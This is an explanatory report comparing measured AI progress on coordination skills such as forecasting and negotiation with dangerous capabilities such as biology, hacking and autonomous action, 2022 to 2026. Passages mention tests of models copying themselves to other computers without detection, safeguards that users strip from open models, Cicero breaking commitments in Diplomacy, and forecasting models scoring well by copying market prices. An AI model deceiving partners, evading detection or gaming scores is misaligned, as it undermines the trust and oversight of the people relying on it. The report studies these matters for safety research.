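# Measured progress of AI coordination skills and dangerous capabilities, 2022 to 2026

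## What is being compared and why the order matters

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), coordination skills are abilities that help people or states reach good agreements and keep them. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could contribute to mass harm. Researchers have measured both since late 2022, usually with different tests and different standards of comparison. Together, the measurements bear on whether AI will become good at helping people foresee trouble, bargain and settle disputes before or after it becomes good at helping them build biological weapons or break into networks.

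The order matters because institutions take time to prepare. An inspection scheme for laboratories, or a pact between rival AI companies to slow down, can take years to negotiate. If tools that shorten this work arrive early, governments can use them while the harmful capabilities are still weak. Otherwise, they have to negotiate during an emergency with the old methods. Neither order guarantees its outcome, since officials may leave good tools unused or cope without them.

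### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that probably nobody can stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is completely effective. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in which order. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, sensors and diagnostics to come early and warfare agents as late as possible. He added that an advance that helps attack and defence equally is usually neutral for security.

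Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, took low-emission technology as a precedent because societies already use the relative timing of inventions in that field to limit a harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the value of delay mathematically. In its model, a technology is in a good or a bad state, and it passes from bad to good at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale of its use and t is time. The rate never rises as l grows, because harms are assumed to be harder to mitigate once a technology is in wide use. Waiting therefore lets society learn whether the technology is dangerous and gives it time to make repairs while they are still easier. Coordination tools could be represented in this model as raising λ, since they would speed up the institutions that make the repairs.

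In late November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought a related idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, to a wider public in the essay "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). Buterin (2025) defines d/acc as building technologies that shift the balance from attack towards defence without giving central authorities more power. Typical examples are air filtering and open-source vaccines, but Buterin also includes prediction markets, in which people bet on future events.

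Buterin found one objection to the programme more compelling than the rest, which was that there may be too little time. Society could build all the protective tools it wanted if very powerful AI were half a century away. But if AI will match people in three years and far exceed them three years after that, building protective tools faster is not enough, and someone must also slow down dangerous technology. Buterin favoured legal liability first and, if that proved too weak, having the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

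The research group Forethought applied the argument to AI's own abilities. Its paper *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up the development of AI systems for forecasting, negotiation and treaty verification. Markets will supply most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, so Forethought thinks deliberate work can sometimes bring one forward by only weeks or months, and perhaps by years if it is neglected. When AI improves quickly, even a small gain could be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the danger it addresses. A group can collect training data, build software around existing models, persuade whoever controls computing power to provide it, and make the product easy to adopt. It can usually do these things alone, whereas delaying a harmful application more often needs wide consent. Forethought also recommends new tests of the desired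 skills. Developers try to improve their systems' test scores, so a good test of negotiation would speed up AI's progress at it.

### Whether the two groups can move apart

All these proposals assume that people can advance one group of abilities more than the other. In a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann doubted this. He held that the parts of technology are so intertwined that suppressing the dangerous ones would require ending all technical progress. He estimated that attempts to separate secret military science from open science had worked for perhaps half a decade.

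General-purpose AI strengthens this doubt, because a single model may have all the abilities. A model that can keep track of a long plan can use that skill in a trade negotiation or a computer intrusion. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the skills that automate valuable work as inherently dual-use, meaning useful for both good and bad ends. The report covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. If every new model improves both groups of skills together, the world may be close to Bostrom's neutral case.

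Coordination skills can also be abused. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* warns that confidential bargaining tools would also help price-fixers, crime rings and coup plotters. Forethought still expects some versions to do more good than harm, depending on the details of their design. A rising negotiation score therefore can't be judged good news without some idea of who will be negotiating, and against whom.

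Still, two abilities that improve at the same pace can become useful at different times, because one may need a higher level of skill than the other before it has any practical effect. Developers can also advance one application faster than models' general ability by building a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, searches, planning steps or several attempts. Attackers can build scaffolds too. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, the UK AI Security Institute compared the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the strongest models in the best scaffolds built by outside developers. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent, and historically a new model in a minimal scaffold did not catch up with the previous generation's best system. The difference between minimal and best scaffolds has since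 shrunk.

Safeguards can also give defenders more time. The institute uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when defenders learn of a capability, or foresee it, and when malicious people can use it in practice. Strong protections on the leading models lengthen the buffer but do not make it permanent, because the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling. In 2025 the institute estimated that the best open models, whose safeguards users can remove, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a comparable period, a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. Carlsmith is unsure that people will get to use such a period and doubts that it would last long.

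People can probably shift the timing of particular applications by months, but nobody has shown that they can keep one group of abilities ahead of the other for long. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the early proposals suggest.

### The seven abilities

Each ability in the table covers a wide range of work, and the task beside it is only one example.

| Group | Ability | What it consists of | A concrete task |
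|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Forecasting | Giving accurate probabilities for future events | State the chance that a ceasefire will still hold in three months |
| Coordination | Negotiation | Reaching a deal with parties who want different things | Agree on price, delivery date and warranty with a seller whose priorities are unknown |
| Coordination | Mediation | Helping others agree, as a neutral party | Interview the members of a divided group in private and draft a statement that most will accept |
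| Coordination | Strategic judgement | Choosing well when other actors respond and results are slow or ambiguous | Advise a government whether to answer a naval blockade with force, sanctions or talks |
| Dangerous | Biology | Giving knowledge or practical help that could serve the making of a biological weapon | Work out why a laboratory procedure with a virus failed |
| Dangerous | Hacking | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems | Break into a simulated company network and reach a protected file |
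| Dangerous | Autonomous action | Pursuing a long task without human help, including in harmful ways | Pass a cloud provider's identity checks and rent computing power |

The groups partly overlap. A hospital scientist may need the same laboratory advice as a terrorist, and a company pays people to break into its network so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. Tests of autonomous action consist largely of harmless, ordinary software work, which testers use as a sign of what a model could do for harmful ends.

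Strategic judgement is the hardest of the seven to score. Forecasts can be checked against what happens. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) contrasts forecasting with scenario planning, in which an AI system plays out the consequences of different policies. Nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and even then nobody can observe what untried policies would have done. Feedback is therefore slower and noisier than for forecasts, which leaves developers with less to train on and testers with less to grade.

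### How to read a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score means little alone, so testers often add a human baseline, which is the result of a stated group of people on the same tasks. From weakest to strongest, these groups are novices with no training in the work, trained people with little experience, professionals, and the best team anyone can assemble. An AI system that beats members of the public at forecasting has passed a lower baseline than one that beats professional biologists at biology, although headline writers may call both superhuman.

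Testers define levels of human skill differently. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute uses four levels: a technical non-expert, an apprentice with one to three years in the field, a practitioner with three to ten, and an expert with at least ten. The top level describes one veteran, so a model could reach it and still fall short of a well-funded team. Experts can also score far below full marks. On the institute's open-ended biology questions, the experts, who had doctorates or equivalent professional experience, scored 38 percent. Beating that score is an achievement, but a model could do so and still get many answers wrong.

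A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Its scores then show that an ability has passed some level, but not by how much. Scores that level off near the maximum can therefore look like a halt in progress even if the models are still improving.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, through better instructions, more attempts or a better scaffold. When the institute's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model for hacking tasks, the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold also reached 25 percent success with about 13 percent of the text budget that the unimproved one needed. Elicitation therefore affects any comparison between the two groups of abilities. If one team works for weeks to get the most out of a model and another types in a single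 plain request, their scores differ partly because of that work, and the abilities may seem to arrive in the wrong order.

### From a test to an effect in the world

A capability shown in a test is a reason, though sometimes a weak one, to expect an effect in the world. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many arguments that a model is safe. The first is that a model that does not show a capability under test probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that testers will see early versions of a dangerous capability before the full one. Both depend on how well anyone can measure and predict what models do. Poor elicitation undermines the first premise, because the model may have an ability that the tester failed to bring out.

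Tests can also overstate what models can do in practice. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out steps towards copying themselves onto other computers, but cautions that its tasks are simplified. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete the steps in sequence and without detection. The institute's work on political persuasion shows a similar gap. Larger models changed more minds in controlled conversations. But when people used a chatbot to research political issues, their belief in true and false claims shifted almost exactly as much as it did for people who searched the internet themselves. Models argued a case in the first experiment and answered questions in the second, which is closer to how most people use them. To close part of the gap between tests and real use, researchers run uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI help.

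The distance between test results and practical use may be longer for coordination skills. A criminal who wants to use a hacking tool needs nobody's permission. A mediator is useful only if all sides accept it, and an AI arbitrator needs courts or a self-enforcing contract to give its rulings force. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main early users of AI for strategic analysis, and says someone inside each organisation must risk their reputation on the new tool. If so, coordination skills would have to be ahead on tests just to be level in practice. The difference varies by skill, though. An official can use a forecast without anyone else's agreement, and building a weapon takes materials and manual skill that no chatbot supplies.

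### The starting point in 2022

In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy, a board game in which players bargain over alliances. It outscored most of the people it played online. General-purpose models of that year had weak dangerous capabilities. On the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions they scored about 40 percent below the expert baseline, which works out to roughly 23 percent of the marks. In early 2023 the best models could complete only hacking tasks that an expert would finish in under ten minutes. Even in late 2023 they completed fewer than 5 percent of the institute's software tasks that would take a person an hour or more.

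On these figures, coordination started earlier, but the comparison is uneven because Meta built Cicero for a single game with fixed rules, while the biology and software scores come from general-purpose models that their developers had not designed for those tests. Part of the difference therefore reflects how much work went into each capability.

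## Forecasts scored against real events

Forecasting has the firmest public record of the four coordination skills, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Two long-running comparisons, the benchmark ForecastBench and a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, measure AI systems against elite human forecasters. The human forecasters led in both in 2025. By the summer of 2026, the gap between them and the best AI entries had narrowed so much that it was not statistically significant in either comparison.

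### Scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters have no incentive to exaggerate in either direction.

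Raw Brier scores mislead when forecasters answer different questions. A person who forecasts only safe parliamentary seats will look better than one who forecasts close races. Murphy (2026) found in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that question difficulty accounted for 62 percent of the variation in performance. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For questions from prediction markets, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price, so a forecaster who scores 0.08 where the market scored 0.10 gets −0.02. For other questions, a statistical model estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill jointly. The benchmark then adds a constant back so that the result can be read like an ordinary Brier score.

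Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who answers 50 percent to every question scores 50.

Metaculus compares two teams with a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the people assigned to what happened. Suppose the bots assign an event a probability of 60 percent and the people assign it 70 percent. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about +29. An average of −20 on such questions means the bots typically assigned the true outcome about 18 percent less probability than the people did.

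### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests language models on 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from statistics such as interest rates, share prices and counts of violent events. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from four forecasting platforms. One of these was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. The overall score weights the two halves equally.

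ForecastBench's human baseline is the median forecast of superforecasters, people whom the company Good Judgment has identified as having a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 of them took part and that each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. ForecastBench also has a median forecast from members of the public, which in 2024 still ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every language model.

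The public's early lead over the models did not last. Halawi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model with web search could approach human accuracy, though their questions and human crowd differed from ForecastBench's. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, ranked the public's median forecast 22nd. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131, where lower is better. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. Answering 50 percent to every question would score 0.25. The superforecasters achieved 68 percent of the possible improvement on that baseline, and GPT-4.5 achieved 60 percent. The models were given plain prompts and no access to news, so their scores probably understated what a well-built system could do.

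The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported the next large change. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is stale or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the final probability. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p = 0.41, so chance would often produce a gap like the one observed even if they were. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

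A high p-value does not prove equality, because a small sample can hide a real difference. Half of the superforecasters' score comes from market questions, but only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, compared with 521 dataset forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on an early leaderboard for those questions. This half of the benchmark suits AI systems because it rewards looking up figures and working out base rates, or how often similar events happened in the past. Market questions more often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on those too, the first that the institute had named as doing so.

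The institute planned to survey a new group of superforecasters in autumn 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December, so the comparison still relies on forecasts that 39 people made in July 2024.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus collects new human forecasts for each comparison. It chooses ten Pro forecasters for their strong records on the platform and gives them about 100 questions that the bots also answer, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see anything the Pros had written. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that bots are not selected for good luck on the questions used in the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, it compares the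 median forecast of the ten bots with that of the ten Pros.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 95% interval −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 |
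| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | two-sided p = 0.935 |

For the first year the bots did not narrow the gap with the Pros, although AI models were improving quickly. Metaculus suggested this was because in 2025 it added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which the bots handled badly, and because the Pros were getting better at working as a team. The bots do seem to have improved as a group, since a simple bot that kept running GPT-4o fell from fourth in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the fourth, though late entrants also affected such rankings.

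The gap between the Pros and the bots then nearly closed. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring tournament in September and found that the Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the rest, though there were too few of each type for firm conclusions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a score and p-value for the summer tournament that together imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could still have a modest lead. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 could also easily be due to chance.

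People stayed ahead for longer in individual rankings than in team scores. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported that nine of the ten did. By summer only four did, and Pros held six of the top ten places. The two teams were almost level in spring even though nine Pros beat every bot, probably because a median cancels mistakes that forecasters make separately. The Pros read each other's forecasts, so their mistakes were probably more alike and the median helped them less.

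Better scaffolds account for part of the bots' progress. Metaculus runs plain bots that do an internet search, use one short prompt and average five answers. The best of these ranked second in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the best one ranked 18th of 173, behind bots that did more elaborate research and used several models. Most makers of the top ten bots were hobbyists, so building a better scaffold did not require a large company.

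Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Pro tournaments are better evidence, because cup entrants choose how many questions to answer and the cup has no panel of matched teams.

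### Are the human baselines fair?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from July 2026, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench, objecting that the institute compared new AI systems with two-year-old forecasts. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. Randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme the company grew out of, found that teams consistently outperformed individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, but the weakness is real, and the institute itself lists the age of its human data as a caveat.

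The statistical link between 2024 and 2026 is also indirect. The superforecasters and the newer systems answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had drawn an unusually easy or hard mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a negligible change in their favour. This check covers only one source of error and cannot show how well the same people would forecast today.

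The Metaculus results address much of the complaint, because Metaculus's Pros are current, work together, and face the same questions as the bots. In July, Good Judgment cited these tournaments as evidence that people still led by a large margin. With the spring analysis, published that September, the tournaments no longer supported that claim. However, Pros are a different group from superforecasters, and they still forecast each question within a few days rather than following it for months.

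ForecastBench's comparison is also uneven because it sets a single AI system against the median forecast of 39 people. A median is usually more accurate than most of the forecasts in it, so a system that ties with it has probably beaten the typical superforecaster in the panel. However, Cassi's system combines several models, so it is also a small group. Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of Pros. In spring 2026, the ten-bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros, while the best single bot scored −4.51. Adding bots to a team helps only if they forecast well. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

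### Copying the market price

For market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the market's probability from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that several models repeated it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and they matched those prices exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Because market prices are accurate, a model can score well by copying them instead of forecasting. Good Judgment complained that the July 2026 report did not establish whether the new leaders were doing the same.

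Dominus later calculated that a forecaster who only copied the market price would score 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions. In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better. Without the market price, the institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5, barely more than they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. With the price they scored 68.1, which was still less than they would have scored by copying it.

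Cassi's system scored about 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some discussed it in their written reasons, so it gave Cassi's system no advantage over them. A system with web search could have looked up a newer price than the one in its prompt, but even the price on the due date would have scored only 72.26. Copying the price therefore explains much of the leaderboard, but probably not the top scores.

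A system that relies on market prices still has trouble when the market is wrong. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system, the market and superforecasters all forecast US interest rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market, and its stated reasons relied heavily on market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100 percent, the market's was in the low 90s, and the AI's was for a time below 90. The superforecasters' higher confidence in one correct forecast is weak evidence that their judgement is better.

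Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that on the eve of the election the superforecasters had a better Brier score over 16 races than the prediction market Polymarket, 0.086 against 0.101. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was undecided at the time; a Democratic loss would have widened the superforecasters' lead. The comparison included no AI system, but it does show that a bot that only tracked Polymarket would have scored worse than the superforecasters. Forecast errors for races on the same night tend to go in the same direction, so these 16 races provide less information than 16 independent ones would.

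### Lucky winners and leaked answers

Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price on the due date, a harder benchmark than the older price in the prompts. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly better. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that might have been no better or worse than the market.

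Dominus argues that these two deserve a test without the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled out its system for leading the same leaderboard on largely the same data. Metaculus handles this problem better by choosing its bot team on separate questions.

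Leakage can also inflate scores. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about past events and try to restrict it to what people knew beforehand. This produces hundreds of results at once, but the answers may be in the model's training data, or a web page with an old date may contain a later update. Murphy used models whose training data ended before the test dates, filtered searches by date, had a second model remove revealing pages, and blocked the sites that report outcomes. An audit still found later information in 1.5 percent of the remaining search results. ForecastBench and Metaculus collect forecasts before the events, so leakage does not affect their findings of near-parity.

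### A baseline without a language model

Murphy also compared four AI forecasting systems with a very simple procedure that uses no language model, on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. For market questions the procedure gives the market price, and for dataset questions it gives the historical frequency for that type of question.

The simple procedure had an overall Brier Index of 69.9. Murphy's system, which keeps a running written summary of its evidence and current probability, scored 73.3, a statistically significant improvement. Cassi's system and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored slightly higher than the procedure and Foresight-32B slightly lower, but chance could explain all three differences. On market questions, no system, including Murphy's, was significantly more accurate than the market price. The language models helped on dataset questions, where Murphy's system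 and Grok were both clearly better than historical frequencies.

Murphy ran the winning system as a backtest, while the other three had made their forecasts before the events. Any leaked answers could therefore have helped only the winner. The comparison does not contradict the July 2026 report's finding, because it is older and Cassi has since improved its system. It does show that a high rank may owe little to the language model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a review from August 2026, cites supporting evidence from an experiment in which researchers removed the language model from several forecasting systems, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

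### What forecasting scores cover

The contests mostly measure how well a system assigns probabilities to short, precisely worded questions. ForecastBench includes questions about distant events, such as whether a person will stand on Mars by 2030, but it can score only those that have resolved. About half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, which means traders already consider the outcome nearly certain. Good Judgment says its clients bring other problems, including new geopolitical situations and risks with little data.

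Policy choices usually depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a ceasefire is if a government lifts its sanctions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute, who were preparing a new test, thought the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

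Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. If governments lift sanctions mainly when peace is already near, ceasefires would follow the decision without resulting from it. To measure causal forecasting, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to compare the outcomes with and without the change. Skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to real events.

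Forecasters also do poorly on AI itself. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. This matters for anyone using forecasts to prepare for dangerous capabilities, because those capabilities depend on AI progress.

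AI has clearly made forecasts cheaper and faster to produce. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team needs thousands of dollars and several weeks per problem, and de Neufville says that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Officials could therefore ask about hundreds of possibilities instead of a few. But in both contests, someone else chose the question, set the deadline and defined what counts as a yes. A mediator who learns that a ceasefire has a 40 percent chance of lasting three months still has to work out what is likely to break it, which concession might help, and whether that concession is worth making.

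## Negotiation contests among AI agents and with people

Negotiation is harder to score than forecasting because no outside event shows who bargained well. Researchers therefore set the payoffs themselves, in board games and classroom exercises, and count what each side gets. By this measure, some AI systems released in 2025 bargained at least as well as trained business students. But the exercises leave out much of what makes treaties hard to negotiate.

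### How Cicero worked

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Before each turn they talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. Everyone needs allies because one player's units can support another's attack, but players can break their promises.

Meta's Cicero used a planning engine to choose its moves in Diplomacy and a language model to write messages about them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from human games (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Software labelled each message with an "intent", the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. During play, the planning engine supplied the intent. If it planned to enter Bulgaria with a partner's help,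 the language model wrote a request for that help.

To predict the other players, the engine assumed that each wanted a strong position but would not stray far from how people usually play. In its calculations, player i picks a policy π_i, which is a set of probabilities over possible moves, to maximise

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the expected value of the policy π_i given the other players' policies, π_−i. A model trained on human games predicts the policy τ_i from the board and the conversation, and D_KL measures how far π_i departs from it. The larger λ is, the closer the prediction stays to human play and the less self-interest shapes it. Conversation affects the plan through τ_i. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, τ_i assigns a withdrawal a higher probability, but the engine can still discount the promise if England would gain by breaking it. Filters then removed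 messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much of it.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes of talk per turn. Meta told Cicero's 82 opponents that they had faced a program only after the research was over. Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for an even split among seven players. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

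### Tactics and talk

These results do not show how much the messages contributed. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested this by having copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent full English messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old human games. The best kind of message added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, messages between copies of one program may carry little new information, so games with people are better evidence of how much messages matter.

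The researchers ran 24 such games, with people in two to four of the seven seats and Cicero in the rest. Cicero won 20, clearly more than the 14 or so it would have won if everyone had been equally skilled, given that it held 99 of the 168 seats. But it was less persuasive than the people. Players entered their planned moves before each round of talk, which let the researchers count how often someone adopted a suggestion they had not already planned to follow. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent for people's suggestions to each other.

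People also distrusted Cicero more than its conduct seemed to justify. They knew that a program was playing, and they suspected that 14.4 percent of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. Yet a text-analysis tool detected that Cicero broke specific commitments to people in 0.76 percent of its messages, about half the rate between people. Only about half of the tool's detections were correct, so the true difference is uncertain. The human players reported lying in roughly 5 percent of their messages to Cicero and 2 percent of their messages to one another. If diplomats reacted the same way, they might distrust and lie to even an honest AI delegate.

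Cicero's design helps explain why its talk added so little. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered only how a message might affect the current turn's moves, not how it might affect a relationship over the whole game. Its strength was choosing moves. A related Meta program, Diplodocus, played a version of the game without talk and also did well with unusual tactics. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus often abandoned areas that people would consider vital so that it could push into others that were easier to defend.

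### General-purpose models in Diplomacy

By 2025 ordinary language models could play the full game without Cicero's special training, once software described the board in text and listed the legal moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid.

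This ranking has no human baseline, and all the models in it are more than a year old. It also depends on how the models are prompted. Small models wasted many turns by leaving their units in place. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to require attacks, Devstral-Small, playing as France, went from winning 3 of 10 games to winning 9 of 10.

Talk also unexpectedly reduced o3's lead over Kimi K2 on the benchmark's score, from a statistically significant 3.1 points to 0.65 points, which could have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Such reluctance loses points in a game with one winner, but it could be useful in a negotiator who has to maintain an agreement. More specialised research has continued to concentrate on moves. *DipLLM* (2025), for example, tested a fine-tuned language model against Cicero in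 games without talk.

### Measuring a bargain

Diplomacy scores mix bargaining with warfare. Business-school exercises isolate the bargaining by giving each side a private sheet listing what every possible term is worth to it. If the talks fail, each side gets its fallback, often called a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that both sides prefer to their fallbacks.

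If a deal is worth u_i to side i, and that side's fallback is worth b_i, then the side gains s_i = u_i − b_i from the deal. The joint surplus is P = s_1 + s_2, and side i's share is s_i / P. A negotiator can gain more by increasing P or by taking a larger share of it.

Suppose an employer and a job candidate are negotiating a salary and a start date. The candidate has another offer worth $80,000 and values a September start $10,000 more than a June one. The employer values the candidate's work at $100,000, would pay $4,000 more for a June start, and gets nothing if the talks fail.

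| Deal | Candidate's gain | Employer's gain | Joint surplus | Fraction of the maximum | Candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $92,000, June | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | 0.80 | 50% |
| $85,000, September | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | 1.00 | 50% |
| $75,000, September | $5,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | 1.00 | 17% |

In the second deal, the candidate accepts $7,000 less in salary than in the first, in exchange for a date worth $10,000 to them. The employer gives up $4,000 in convenience and saves $7,000 in salary. Both are $3,000 better off because each conceded on the issue that mattered less to it. The third deal creates as much total value as the second, but the employer takes most of it. The two sides have to learn about each other's priorities to find the better date, and each risks revealing how little it would accept.

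### PieArena: creating value

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts several negotiation exercises from business-school courses. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds, and a program calculates the value of the final terms. The researchers collected over 25,000 transcripts from AI agents and 167 sessions involving students at the end of a negotiation course. They cite Herbst and Schwarz (2011), who found that professional negotiators did not significantly outperform trained students. Still, the students are a lower baseline than diplomats with decades of practice.

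The researchers began with 326 models and kept 13. One screening test was a property sale in which no deal was possible, because the buyer wanted full freedom to redevelop the site and the seller insisted on preserving its use. Of the 232 models that ran reliably, only 149 walked away in all six attempts. The results below therefore come from models selected partly for consistently refusing an impossible deal.

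In one job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the largest possible joint surplus. Each model negotiated the same exercise 20 times against a copy of itself, first without a scaffold and then with one. Before each message, the scaffold had the model privately summarise the offers and the other side's likely priorities, then plan its next step.

| Negotiators | Plain | With scaffold |
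|---|---|---|
| Business students | 0.874 | not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
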